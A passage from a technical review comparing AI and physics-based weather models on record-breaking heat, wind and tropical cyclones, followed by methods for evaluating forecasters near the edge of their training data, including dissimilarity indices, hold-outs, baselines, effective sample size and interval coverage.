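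For wind, the error axis extends to −12 metres per second for records broken by at least 6 metres per second. If a curve comes close to −12, the typical forecast was well below the old record. A forecast storm that is too smooth or in the wrong place can explain such a large shortfall, but a cap at the old record can't. The axis for cold records, which goes up to 10 °C, raises the same doubt about a cap. But these are axis ranges, not measurements, so they set only rough limits on the errors.

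HRES had much less bias, but still some. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, described HRES's error as nearly constant for temperature records. The published version describes it this way only for cold records, and reports that HRES mildly underestimates heat records as the record-breaking margin grows.

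### Does the type of forecast explain the gap?

Wessel and colleagues blame the comparison itself, because the AI models estimate a conditional mean and HRES is a single physical run.

This explains one of Zhang's findings. The AI models forecast too few records, as even a perfect forecast of the conditional mean would, while HRES forecast about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

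Predicting the conditional mean does not explain the bias on extremes, because a random draw from the correct distribution has the same bias and a larger RMSE. If forecasts from HRES, a physics-based model, were only such draws, they should have had a larger RMSE on record-breaking weather than those of an AI model with the same information.

Wessel's own results suggest that HRES is not interchangeable with the members of the IFS ensemble. In more than 80% of record cases in 2022, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the ensemble mean. An interchangeable member would do so only about half the time, however hot the day turned out to be. One difference is grid spacing, which in 2022 was about 9 kilometres for HRES and about 18 for the ensemble, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* HRES may therefore have captured hot valleys and coastal plains that the ensemble smoothed out. It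 may also generally forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble.

Zhang's team also ran two tests in which a conditional mean should have had the advantage. The first measured precision and recall. If a model forecasts 80 records, 60 of those occur, and 100 occur in total, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. The team shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by the same number of local standard deviations and recorded both values after each shift. This can correct forecasts that are merely too mild everywhere. HRES still had the higher precision at any given recall, for all three kinds of record and at every lead time.

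A perfect conditional mean would beat a random draw from the conditional distribution on this test. If 90% of the variance is predictable, and each forecaster names as many days as actually end up more than three standard deviations above average, about 59% of the days named by the conditional mean would be correct, compared with about 45% for the random draw.

In the second test, the team kept only the cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record. Selecting cases by forecast instead of outcome avoids the forecaster's dilemma. HRES again had the lower RMSE, although a perfect conditional mean would have beaten it here too. The test covers far fewer cases and only one AI model, but the two results together make it hard to attribute the whole gap to the type of forecast, so GraphCast probably had a real weakness on records.

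### Two newer ensembles and the heat of 2022

In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the April study, called GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi an "older generation" of models. Sebastian Engelke, one of the study's authors, agreed in the same article that models which produce several possible futures are more likely to predict record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that by June his team was testing such models and suspected that they would have similar trouble extrapolating.

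Wessel and colleagues found little sign of that problem for heat. They tested two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on land temperatures throughout 2022. WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) was trained to minimise the CRPS. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, uses diffusion, as StormGen does. They compared both with the 50-member IFS ensemble, as issued and after a statistical correction. The correction, fitted on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, adjusts the mean and spread separately for each grid cell and lead time and assumes a normal distribution.

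They also took the old records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, but used a separate record for each time of day. A very warm night could therefore count as record-breaking even if it was cooler than the afternoon record. For the actual temperature, they used HRES-fc0, the state of the atmosphere from which ECMWF starts each HRES forecast.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | IFS, corrected | IFS, as issued |
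|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score improvement on the IFS as issued, hottest 10% | 23% | 16% | 11% | – |
| Brier score improvement on the IFS as issued, records | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Occurrence ratio for records | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records hotter than every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The first three rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from half a day to five days. Both AI ensembles kept or increased their lead as the threshold rose to the old record. The IFS, by contrast, underestimated the chance of records most of all. Its occurrence ratio (observed exceedances divided by the number forecast) was 1.14 for the hottest 10% and 1.48 for records.

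Even a perfect ensemble sometimes has every member below a record. Under the normal model, a perfect 50-member ensemble misses an outcome three standard deviations above average about 4% of the time when 99% of the variance is predictable, 11% of the time at 90%, and 26% at 70%. The AI ensembles therefore miss records about as often as expected of a good ensemble, and the IFS misses them far too often.

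The statistically corrected IFS missed no more records than the AI ensembles, which suggests that much of the IFS's problem was local bias and too little spread, not an inability to forecast heatwaves. But the corrected IFS forecast about 39% more records than occurred (an occurrence ratio of 0.72), and additional hot ensemble members reduce the number of misses. On the Brier score, which also penalises false alarms, WeatherNext 2 beat the corrected forecasts by about 12% and WeatherGen beat them by about 8%.

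The AI ensembles' lead varied by region. WeatherNext 2's lead was largest in Asia, at 31–32%, and much smaller in Africa and the southern middle latitudes. WeatherGen's lead on records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern middle latitudes. These figures come from a single year, so a few heatwaves could change them considerably.

On 19 July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all broke their 1979–2017 temperature records. Four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles had similar forecasts for London. The IFS ensemble then narrowed around a temperature that was too low, and at both 36 and 12 hours ahead, even its hottest member was below the actual temperature. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. For Brussels, the AI forecasts were too hot at first but later corrected this, while the IFS forecasts stayed too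 low.

The severity of the forecast heat was also about right. The new records were spread almost evenly across the part of the forecast distribution above the old record, with a maximum deviation below 2 percentage points for both AI ensembles. If the ensembles had been unable to forecast heat far beyond old records, too many of the new records would have fallen near the top of that range. This is better evidence against a general cap than any score in the table. But most records are broken by a small margin, and a cap that affected only the most extreme 1% of them would shift this measure by about 1 percentage point, too little to notice. Wessel's team did not look separately at records broken by 5 or 6 degrees, as Zhang's team did.

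The comparison also does not show how the AI ensembles would perform against today's IFS. ECMWF halved the IFS ensemble's grid spacing to about 9 kilometres in June 2023, which may have removed some of the local errors.

### Which temperatures count as true?

Both teams measured forecasts against reconstructions of the weather, not against thermometer readings alone. The two reconstructions, ERA5 and HRES-fc0, both rely on the IFS, but HRES-fc0 uses a newer version and has a grid spacing of 9 kilometres, compared with 31 for ERA5. These differences hardly affect how models rank on ordinary days, but they matter much more for records, because half a degree can decide whether a record was broken.

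By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818. Only 317,268 appear in both. Many of the others have a match in the other dataset on a neighbouring day or in a neighbouring cell, but HRES-fc0 also has many more records than ERA5 along coasts and over mountains.

The next table shows which ensemble was better at forecasting whether a record would be broken, as measured by the Brier score. Forecasts started at midnight UTC, so three-day forecasts are for night-time over most of the world's land and 3.5-day forecasts are mostly for daytime.

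| Source of the actual temperature | 3 days ahead | 3.5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | AI ensembles | AI ensembles |
| ERA5 | IFS | AI ensembles |
| 5,778 weather stations | AI ensembles, by 7% and 10% | AI ensembles, by 16% and 19% |

The developers of both AI ensembles trained them on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0. The ensembles learned the local detail of HRES-fc0, such as hot valleys, and lost most of their lead in mountainous areas when Wessel's team scored them against ERA5. On 2020 data, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. These scores therefore partly measure how well a model agrees with the dataset it was trained on.

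The station observations give the fairest of the three comparisons, because neither AI ensemble trained on them directly. The AI ensembles do better than the IFS in this comparison, but the forecasts look much less reliable. About half of the station records (50–52%) were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble. A thermometer can be hotter than the average over its grid cell, so any forecast on this grid would miss some station records. Still, someone using these forecasts for a particular town shouldn't rely on their near-perfect calibration against HRES-fc0.

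Wessel's team also tried a correction that treats the disagreements between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as random errors in the record of what happened. After the correction, the AI ensembles scored better whichever dataset was used as the truth. The correction is conservative, but it pools all grid cells together, even though the disagreements cluster over mountains and coasts.

Zhang's comparison has a version of this problem too. The main test takes its list of records from ERA5, scores the AI models against ERA5, and scores HRES against HRES-fc0. This can favour HRES on records, although it is the usual practice. Suppose the old record is 40 °C, and on some day ERA5 has 41 °C and HRES-fc0 has 40.4 °C. If GraphCast and HRES both forecast 40.4 °C, GraphCast is scored as 0.6 °C too low and HRES as exactly right. Because the cases are selected for being extreme in ERA5, the ERA5 values for them will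 on average be more extreme than the HRES-fc0 values. Zhang and colleagues found a slight difference of this kind for heat and cold.

Another asymmetry puts HRES at a disadvantage. The AI models started from ERA5, whose state for midnight or noon uses observations from up to nine hours later, while HRES-fc0 uses observations from up to only three hours later. Nobody has measured which of the two asymmetries has the larger effect.

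To remove the mismatch, the team also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, taking both the records and the actual values from HRES-fc0. HRES was still better. For heat, this is fairly convincing because the number of records barely changed, from 162,751 to 170,136. For wind, the number rose from 53,345 to 338,235, probably mostly because HRES-fc0 has stronger local winds than ERA5, the source of the old records. HRES reproduces such winds because it is the same model on the same grid. Pangu-Weather was trained only on ERA5, so the wind comparison partly tests whether it can reproduce a dataset it wasn't trained on.

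### Had the models already trained on these records?

A record against 1979–2017 is only outside a model's training range if the model's training stopped there.

| Model | Years of training data | Test year | Had it trained on the test year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather, FuXi | 1979–2017 | 2020 | No |
| GraphCast | 1979–2017 | 2018 | No |
| GraphCast, later version | 1979–2019 | 2020 | No |
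| GraphCast, operational | Fine-tuned on 2016–2021 | 2020 | Yes |
| WeatherNext 2, WeatherGen | Fine-tuning years not stated | 2022 | Unclear |

The later version of GraphCast was also trained on 2018 and 2019, so some of its "records" in 2020 may have been milder than values from those years at the same place. The operational version's fine-tuning data included all of 2020, and with it the records on which the model did worse than HRES. A lack of examples beyond the old record therefore can't fully explain its worse performance. The LSTMs that could not reproduce a flood in their own training data failed in a similar way. Both failures probably occurred because a few extreme cases have little influence on the average training error.

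The more favourable result could also reflect training on the test year, 2022. Wessel and colleagues don't list which years of HRES-fc0 data WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen trained on. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tests the same two systems only on 2025, with test years chosen to suit each model's training and fine-tuning periods. This doesn't show that either system trained on 2022, but if one did, its forecasts for that year would look better than they should, and its good calibration on that year's records would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones. Repeating the analysis on 2025 would show whether the good calibration holds in a later year.

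Even when a record is new to the model, it is a record only for that location, and the Dubai experiment suggested that GraphCast can learn from similar weather elsewhere. Wessel's team accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and claim only that any such limits did not make the AI ensembles worse than the IFS at forecasting record heat.

### Identical forecasts, different scores

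The two studies differ in many ways, so it helps to hold everything fixed except the score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* does this for HRES and the operational versions of three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. Each model made 708 forecasts from the same ECMWF analyses in 2022, a year that none of the AI models had trained on. The paper uses Zhang's definition of a record and scores all four models against the ECMWF analysis they started from.

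The researchers scored these forecasts by mean squared error, by a version of the CRPS for single forecasts, and by three measures that emphasise extremes. Every score used the same pairs of forecast and outcome and the same records, so any change in ranking between scores comes from the scores themselves. They conclude that the evaluation method shapes the ranking of the models. Which model is better on records therefore depends on which errors matter most. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply may prefer the model that catches more records, but a grid operator who has to shut down a factory for each warning may not.

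*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a different method to compare Zhang's three original models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES. For each model, the method estimates the distribution of outcomes that followed each forecast value, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, and then scores those distributions. This corrects for shrinkage towards the mean before scoring, so a model is not penalised if, for example, it forecasts 37 °C on days that turn out to average 38 °C.

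GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and rain in most settings. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose to record-breaking values. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's precision and recall results, which also account for forecasts that are uniformly too mild. Those results use the same adjustment everywhere, measured in local standard deviations, which can't correct errors whose pattern varies from place to place. The reference data may also have contributed to the disagreement.

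The method learns its correction from the same outcomes it then scores, which is a drawback near the edge of the training data. It can relate a forecast of 37 °C to a record of 41 °C only because the test set contains such records. Nobody could make that correction before the first such record occurred. The scores show that the forecasts contain more information about extremes than the raw values suggest, but a forecasting office would not have had that information in usable form.

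### Tropical cyclones: better tracks, weak winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than temperature because they are smaller and rarer, whereas temperature varies smoothly and a single year provides hundreds of thousands of records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares AI ensembles with the physics-based IFS ensemble on 178 cyclones. For the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, the AI ensembles were GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For the 53 storms in 2025, they were WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) and the operational GenCast, the two systems that Wessel's team tested.

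The researchers turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and checked how much probability the map assigned to where the storm went. This is better than measuring the error of the average track. If half the members predict that a storm will turn north and half predict that it will turn west, the average track runs between the two, along a path that no member predicted.

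| | Share of storms on which it beat the IFS ensemble |
|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3, 2021–2023 | 58% |
| GenCast, 2021–2023 | 68% |
| Operational GenCast, 2025 | 78% |
| WeatherNext 2, 2025 | about 90% |

The comparison uses 106 of the earlier storms and 41 of the later ones, because the others appeared in too few ensemble members. It covers only known storms that reached hurricane strength, so it does not penalize an ensemble for predicting cyclones that never formed. Other tests have had different results. In TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, the US physics-based ensemble forecast storm tracks better than the AI ensembles did, according to the paper.

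Average scores again did not show all the differences between models. GenCast's CRPS (lower is better) was only about 1% lower than FourCastNet 3's over the whole globe, but 3–5% lower near cyclones for most lead times up to nine days. Despite its better score near cyclones, GenCast underestimated their peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did for about the first six days.

WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast also forecast peak winds that were too weak in 2025, while the IFS stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0. The training data offer a simpler explanation than another failure to extrapolate. Cyclone winds in ERA5 are even further below HRES-fc0 than those in either AI ensemble, so a model that learned perfectly from ERA5 would also make storms too weak. The distribution of storm strength in the AI forecasts stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0.

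The storms were otherwise realistic. In the AI ensembles, stronger winds went with lower pressures almost as consistently as in HRES-fc0, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88. Most of the cases were also less extreme than the word "cyclone" suggests. The strongest wind near the storm averaged 19.5 metres per second in HRES-fc0, below the hurricane threshold of 33, because the average covers fifteen days, including the storm's beginning and end.

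Splitting the earlier storms by strength gives the clearest sign of trouble near the edge of the training data. FourCastNet 3's track score got steadily worse from Category 1 to Category 5, while the IFS did worst on Category 2 and then improved, so the strongest storms were not simply the hardest to track. GenCast was also trained on ERA5, but its scores rose and fell with the IFS's, which suggests that FourCastNet 3's decline is due more to the model itself than to a shortage of strong cyclones in the data.

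## How should a forecaster be tested near the edge?

Splitting the cyclones by category exposed a weakness in FourCastNet 3 that its average score did not show. But when a forecast goes out, nobody knows how strong the storm will become, so the split sorts cases by outcome, which can make even a perfect forecaster look bad. A tester can avoid this by sorting the cases before looking at any errors, using only information available at forecast time.

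### Fix the regions before seeing the results

The tester first writes down which cases count as the edge, which score to use and which simpler forecast to compare with. One way to define the edge is by the inputs, for example all starting states with drier soil than 99% of the training data. A clear bias on such a group points to a fault in the model. The other way is by the outcome, using a threshold from past data, such as the 1979–2017 record for each place and month. The score then has to include every forecast, even those for days without an extreme, because scoring only the extremes rewards exaggerated forecasts.

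The size of the test region is a compromise between the number of cases and how unusual they are. The outermost 10% provides plenty of cases, but most are only mildly unusual. The outermost 0.1% may consist of a single heatwave.

### Measure each case's distance from the training data

Distance to the nearest training case depends on the units of the variables, and it gives a useless variable as much weight as a crucial one. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, address both problems. They developed their method for maps of, for example, soil and vegetation, where a model predicts values for places nobody has measured, but it works for any short list of inputs.

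They subtract each variable's training mean, divide by its standard deviation, and multiply by a weight $w_j$ that measures how much the model relies on that variable. The distance between two cases $a$ and $b$, expressed in standard deviations, is then

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{j} w_j^2\,(a_j - b_j)^2},$$

and the dissimilarity index of a new case $k$ is

$$\text{DI}_k = \frac{\min_i d(k, x_i)}{\bar{d}},$$

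where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between pairs of training cases. In their illustration the nearest training case is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The new case is further from its nearest neighbour than two training cases typically are from each other. An exact copy of a training case has an index of 0.

The area of applicability consists of all cases whose index is below a threshold. Inside it, the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. To set the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma calculate each training case's index using only neighbours outside its fold (the part of the data held back together with it), because the model was trained only on cases outside that fold when it predicted this one. They tried several thresholds in 972 simulations, and the 95th percentile of the training cases' index values worked best. With that threshold,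 the average gap between the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area was close to zero.

The threshold has changed since then. The journal version of *Predicting into unknown space?* uses the highest training value that remains after removing outliers. *waywiser* (2023), a software paper, gives the rule as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the index values were normally distributed, about 0.35% of the training cases would exceed this threshold, compared with 5% under the original rule. Two studies that report an area of applicability can therefore be using quite different definitions of it.

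A global weather model has millions of inputs, which is too many for this index. The tester can instead pick a few summary variables, such as a storm's central pressure, its latitude and the temperature of the sea below it, but a case that is typical in those variables can still be unusual in one the tester left out. Alternatively, the tester can measure the distance between the network's internal representations of the inputs.

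These internal descriptions can reveal differences that are hard to see in the maps. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) trained a small classifier on an AI weather model's internal numbers to distinguish the model's one-step forecasts from real ERA5 maps. The two looked much alike, but the classifier was right almost 100% of the time. A rollout feeds these forecasts back into the model, so the input may already be unfamiliar at the second step, and a tester who checks only the starting state will miss this. But a classifier can also pick up harmless differences, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much they degrade the forecast.

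### Hold out whole regions, periods and kinds of event

A validation error applies to cases about as far from the training data as the held-out cases were. Meyer and Pebesma show this with 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Holding out random points gave an RMSE of 0.021, and holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each estimate was about right within its own area of applicability. For the random test, that area was small and close to the clusters, where hardly anyone needs a prediction, and the true RMSE was 0.024. For the cluster test, the area was much larger and the true RMSE was 0.043.

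Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, recommend choosing hold-outs that resemble the intended use. If half of the real predictions will be more than 100 kilometres from the nearest measurement, about half of the held-out points should be that far from the nearest training point. Their software tries many ways of grouping the data into folds and keeps the one whose distances come closest to those expected in use. Matching the distances can also make a test easier than holding out large blocks would. If the measurements are spread evenly over the map, large blocks test the model on gaps it will never have to fill.

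A tester can hold out whole years, river basins or classes of storms from a forecaster's training data. A class of storms has to be removed from the data for every location at once, not catchment by catchment as in the flood study by Frame and colleagues. When retraining is too expensive, as it is for the largest weather models, the tester can use years later than both the training and fine-tuning data.

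### Plot error against distance

A plot of error against distance from the training data shows whether the forecaster gets worse near the edge. If the error stays flat, the training data probably cover the test cases well enough. If it climbs, the plot shows where the average error stops being a useful guide.

Meyer and Pebesma's main case study used a simulated environmental variable between 0 and 1 across Europe. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 50 random points.

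| | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.08 |
| Inside the area of applicability | 0.07 |
| Outside it | 0.38 |
| Whole map | 0.10 |

These figures imply that only about 4% of the map was outside, so the error there, though five times as large, hardly affected the total. The index correlated with the absolute error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the weights. Disagreement among the trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of the errors. The conditions were favourable, though, because the simulated variable was an exact function of the inputs, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data.

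The strongest quantitative evidence for weather comes from *Less is more* (2026), which tested models that add kilometre-scale detail to coarse maps of extreme heat. Across 112 pairs of a model and a held-out month, the climatological distance between the month and the training data explained 90% of the variance in error, while the number of training months explained 7%. A model trained on one July had an error of 26.7 K in January, and adding a second July changed the error to 26.6 K. Increasing the training set from four months to six, none of them January, only reduced the January error from 13.2 K to 12.2 K.

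This is good evidence that more data of the same kind helps little with distant cases. It is less useful for judging a heatwave slightly beyond the record, because much of the distance here comes from the difference between seasons. The 112 pairs also reuse the same models and months, so they aren't independent results.

In *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024) ran a simpler check on real forecasts. Their model corrects a gridded forecast for 11 sites in Australia, and they retrained it every week on the previous nine weeks of data. They flagged a forecast whenever its most important input was outside the training range, which happened for about 0.5% of the data. The flagged forecasts had a higher RMSE than average at almost every site, and at one site their RMSE for dew point was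 up to twice the average. More elaborate density measures did no better at finding bad forecasts.

Their model is XGBoost, which adds up decision trees and gives a constant output beyond the last split. A ReLU network can continue along a slope there, so the factor of two does not apply to neural networks. The check still applies because it needs only the inputs and the training range. It is probably especially well suited to LSTMs and other networks whose outputs level off.

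Two other studies offer weaker evidence. In *DJEnsemble*, Souto, Pereira and colleagues (2020) plotted error against distance for 13 neural networks that forecast temperature, using 50 datasets for each. Every curve rose throughout. But they made the datasets more distant by adding more and more random noise, which nobody can forecast, so even a perfect forecaster's error would have risen.

Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, studied programs that search for a formula to fit the data. They counted the 10% of cases with the lowest estimated density as extrapolation and plotted errors against density and against distance from the centre of the training data. Errors grew as density fell and distance increased, but the plots cover one run on one dataset, and the researchers call the trend with density slight.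 Distance from the centre is also a risky measure because it would wrongly count the calm day on the windy ridge as familiar.

### When distance is a poor guide

A model can still predict accurately far from its training data if the relationship it learned holds there. Meyer and Pebesma therefore take a high index to mean that the error is unknown, not that it is large.

A case close to the training data can still be hard to forecast. When the inputs contain little information about the outcome, most of the error is noise, which the index can't predict. Han and colleagues tried to catch hard cases near the training data by checking the three closest training cases and flagging a forecast if the model had fitted those badly. The RMSE of the flagged forecasts ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 times the average, so at some sites they were more accurate than average.

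When the index measures only the distance to the nearest training case, one old heatwave gives every similar day a low index, even though a model learns very little from a single example. Counting the training cases within a fixed distance, or averaging the distance to the nearest ten, makes the index less dependent on one case.

Finally, transforming a variable changes the index. Taking the logarithm of rainfall, for example, puts extreme storms closer to ordinary ones. A random forest makes essentially the same predictions either way, but the area of applicability can change a lot. The tester should therefore choose the transformations when choosing the regions, before seeing any errors.

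### Compare with a simple baseline on the same cases

Rising errors don't prove that the model is at fault, because unusual weather may be harder for any method to forecast. In one week that Han and colleagues show in detail, the dew point suddenly fell below anything in the nine weeks of training data, and their model badly overestimated it. The gridded forecast that they were correcting was also too high. On another day, a flagged temperature forecast was still more accurate than the gridded one.

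The tester therefore needs a second forecast for exactly the same cases. It can be a physics-based forecast, the long-term average or simply today's value repeated. Suppose the model's RMSE doubles at the edge, from 1.0 to 2.0. The proportion of the baseline's squared error that the model removes separates two explanations:

| Baseline RMSE, ordinary cases | Baseline RMSE, edge | Squared error removed, ordinary cases | Squared error removed, edge |
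|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 56% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 56% | −23% |

In the first row, the edge cases are harder, but the model keeps its full advantage over the baseline. In the second row, the model becomes worse than the baseline, so a user could switch to the baseline whenever the index is high.

Ramlan and colleagues report that models that scored well on familiar cases almost always scored well on sparse ones too. This pattern may not be reliable, because in time series comparisons by Cerqueira and colleagues, the best network overall lost to a classical method on anomalies. However, those were anomalies in the outcome.

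### Count events, not forecasts

Suppose a test set has 20,000 forecasts, so the outermost 1% contains 200. If those 200 come from eight heatwaves, with 25 forecasts each, they provide much less evidence than 200 independent forecasts would. A model that gets a heatwave wrong on Tuesday afternoon will probably also get it wrong that evening and in the next town.

If $n$ forecasts come in events of $m$ forecasts each, and the squared errors within an event have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

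$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The table shows how this affects the 95% confidence interval when the measured RMSE at the edge is 3.0 °C. The intervals are approximate and assume normally distributed errors.

| Correlation within an event | Effective sample size | 95% confidence interval for the RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.7 to 3.3 °C |
| 0.2 | 34 | 2.4 to 3.9 °C |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2.2 to 4.6 °C |
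| 1 | 8 | 2.0 to 5.7 °C |

Someone who treats all 200 forecasts as independent will be confident that the edge error is at least 2.7 °C. With an effective sample of eight, the edge error could be 2 °C or nearly 6 °C. Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the effective sample more than 80% smaller than 200.

Eight events are too few to estimate the correlation well, so it is safer to average the errors within each event and work with the eight averages. It is also safer to compare the model with a baseline event by event. If the model beats the baseline in all eight events, chance is an unlikely explanation, because if two forecasters were equally good, one or the other would win all eight only 0.8% of the time. One or the other would win at least seven 7% of the time, and at least six 29% of the time.

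Collecting more forecasts from the same eight heatwaves hardly helps. The tester needs data from more years or places, or must widen the test range to include less extreme conditions.

### The worst of many regions

Dividing the data in every possible way and reporting the region with the highest error can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model is equally good everywhere, and someone divides the test set into 50 regions with 20 independent cases each. The worst region will typically have an RMSE about 35% above the true value by chance.

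A model's errors on its apparent weak spots can be smaller on new data than on the data used to find them. Han and colleagues trained a decision tree to find groups of cases on which their model did badly, and kept groups that had at least 1% of the training data and an RMSE at least twice the overall one. On new data, the RMSE in these groups was only 1.1 to 1.7 times the average. Changes in the weather between training and testing may explain some of the decline, but choosing groups for their high error would produce a decline even without such changes.

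Searching for weak spots is still worthwhile, because nobody can think of them all in advance. The tester should search one part of the data and measure the error in another, keeping each event whole so that one heatwave doesn't end up in both. A report should also give the number of regions examined, because one bad region out of three chosen beforehand is much stronger evidence of a real weakness than one out of 500.

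### Do the intervals hold at the edge?

Many forecasters also give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. A common method uses the model's errors on a set of past cases to find the width that would have covered 90% of the outcomes, then applies that width to every new forecast. If the new cases come from the same distribution, coverage is about 90% on average, but the method doesn't guarantee this in any particular region.

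Average coverage hides a bad region just as average error does. If the intervals cover only 50% of outcomes in the outermost 1% of cases, 90.4% coverage everywhere else still brings the average to 90%.

Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so a 90% interval extends 1.64 °C on each side of the forecast. If the standard deviation doubles at the edge and the interval stays the same width, it will contain 59% of outcomes. If the forecasts there are also 2 °C too low on average, that share falls to 40%.

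Meyer and Pebesma illustrate how an interval can keep the same width beyond the training data. They fitted a straight line and a random forest to data with one input. The line's interval widened with distance from the centre of the data, as its variance formula requires. The random forest's interval came from the spread of its trees, and its width was constant beyond the last training case because each tree repeats its outermost value there. An ensemble of neural networks can have the same problem if all its members learned from the same data and extrapolate in the same way. But the networks that Kang and colleagues trained to output distributions gave wider distributions for unfamiliar inputs.

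The tester should measure coverage in the same distance bands as the error, because grouping by outcome is misleading here too. Under the normal model from earlier, with 90% of the variance predictable, a perfect forecaster's 90% interval contains only 77% of outcomes three standard deviations above average, and 65% of those at four. The most recent large test, Wessel and colleagues' comparison with weather stations, also groups by outcome, so selection explains some of the heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member.

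With only eight events, even a correct interval can look wrong. If the true coverage is 90% and the outcomes are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight falls outside the interval. The chance of three or more misses is about 4%, so that many would be a reasonable ground for suspicion.

### What to report beside the average

A useful report gives the same few numbers for every region, next to the overall score. The table is an invented example for the 20,000 forecasts above, with temperatures in °C. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals that treat each event as one case.

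| Distance from training data | Forecasts | Events | Bias | RMSE | Baseline RMSE | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 95% | 19,000 | 500 | 0.0 | 0.95 (0.89–1.01) | 1.40 | 90% |
| Next 4% | 800 | 30 | −0.2 | 1.30 (1.04–1.74) | 1.70 | 88% |
| Outermost 1% | 200 | 8 | −1.5 | 3.00 (2.0–5.7) | 2.60 | 62% |
| All | 20,000 | 538 | 0.0 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 90% |

The text around such a table should state how the tester measured distance, when they fixed the bands, which years the model trained and fine-tuned on, and which dataset supplied the true values. Without the training years, readers can't tell whether the outermost 1% was new to the model.

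In the bottom row, the model beats the baseline comfortably and its intervals are well calibrated. The row above it gives good reason to distrust the intervals at the edge, but it doesn't show which forecast is better there. If the baseline won six of the eight events, its lead could easily be luck, and a forecasting office would do well to look at both forecasts until it has seen more such events.

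## What reduces the error at the edge?

The most obvious way to reduce a forecaster's error at the edge of its training data is to train it on cases more extreme than any it will have to forecast. Where that isn't possible, people can build prior knowledge into the model, change the training objective, or stop using the network outside the range of the training data. Each of these approaches has worked in at least one experiment, but most can also make the forecasts worse.

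### Training on a wider range than needed

In *HiPreNets*, Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026) fitted networks to the two-input formula $a(1/b - 1)$, using a million noise-free points. They trained some networks on exactly the range of interest and others on a wider range, from 1 to 5 for both inputs. The table gives the errors in billionths.

| Range of interest | Training range | RMSE | Largest error |
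|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 4.9 | 1.1 to 4.9 | 352 | 112,100 |
| 1.1 to 4.9 | 1 to 5 | 61 | 2,569 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0.19 | 106 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 27 | 128 |

Widening the training range slightly made the largest error 44 times smaller, but doubling the range's width made the RMSE 145 times larger. The network trained only on 2 to 4 was extremely accurate except in a few spots, and its largest error was about 560 times its RMSE. For the network trained on the doubled range, the largest error was only about five times the RMSE. Its errors were more even, mostly because the small ones had grown.

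Mulle and colleagues blame thinner data and a network that has to fit a wider range. When the training range is twice as wide, only a quarter of the million points fall between 2 and 4. But 250,000 noise-free points are plenty for two inputs, so the shape of the formula probably matters more. The curve $1/b$ bends eight times as sharply at $b = 1$ as at $b = 2$, and a small network has to use much of its capacity there.

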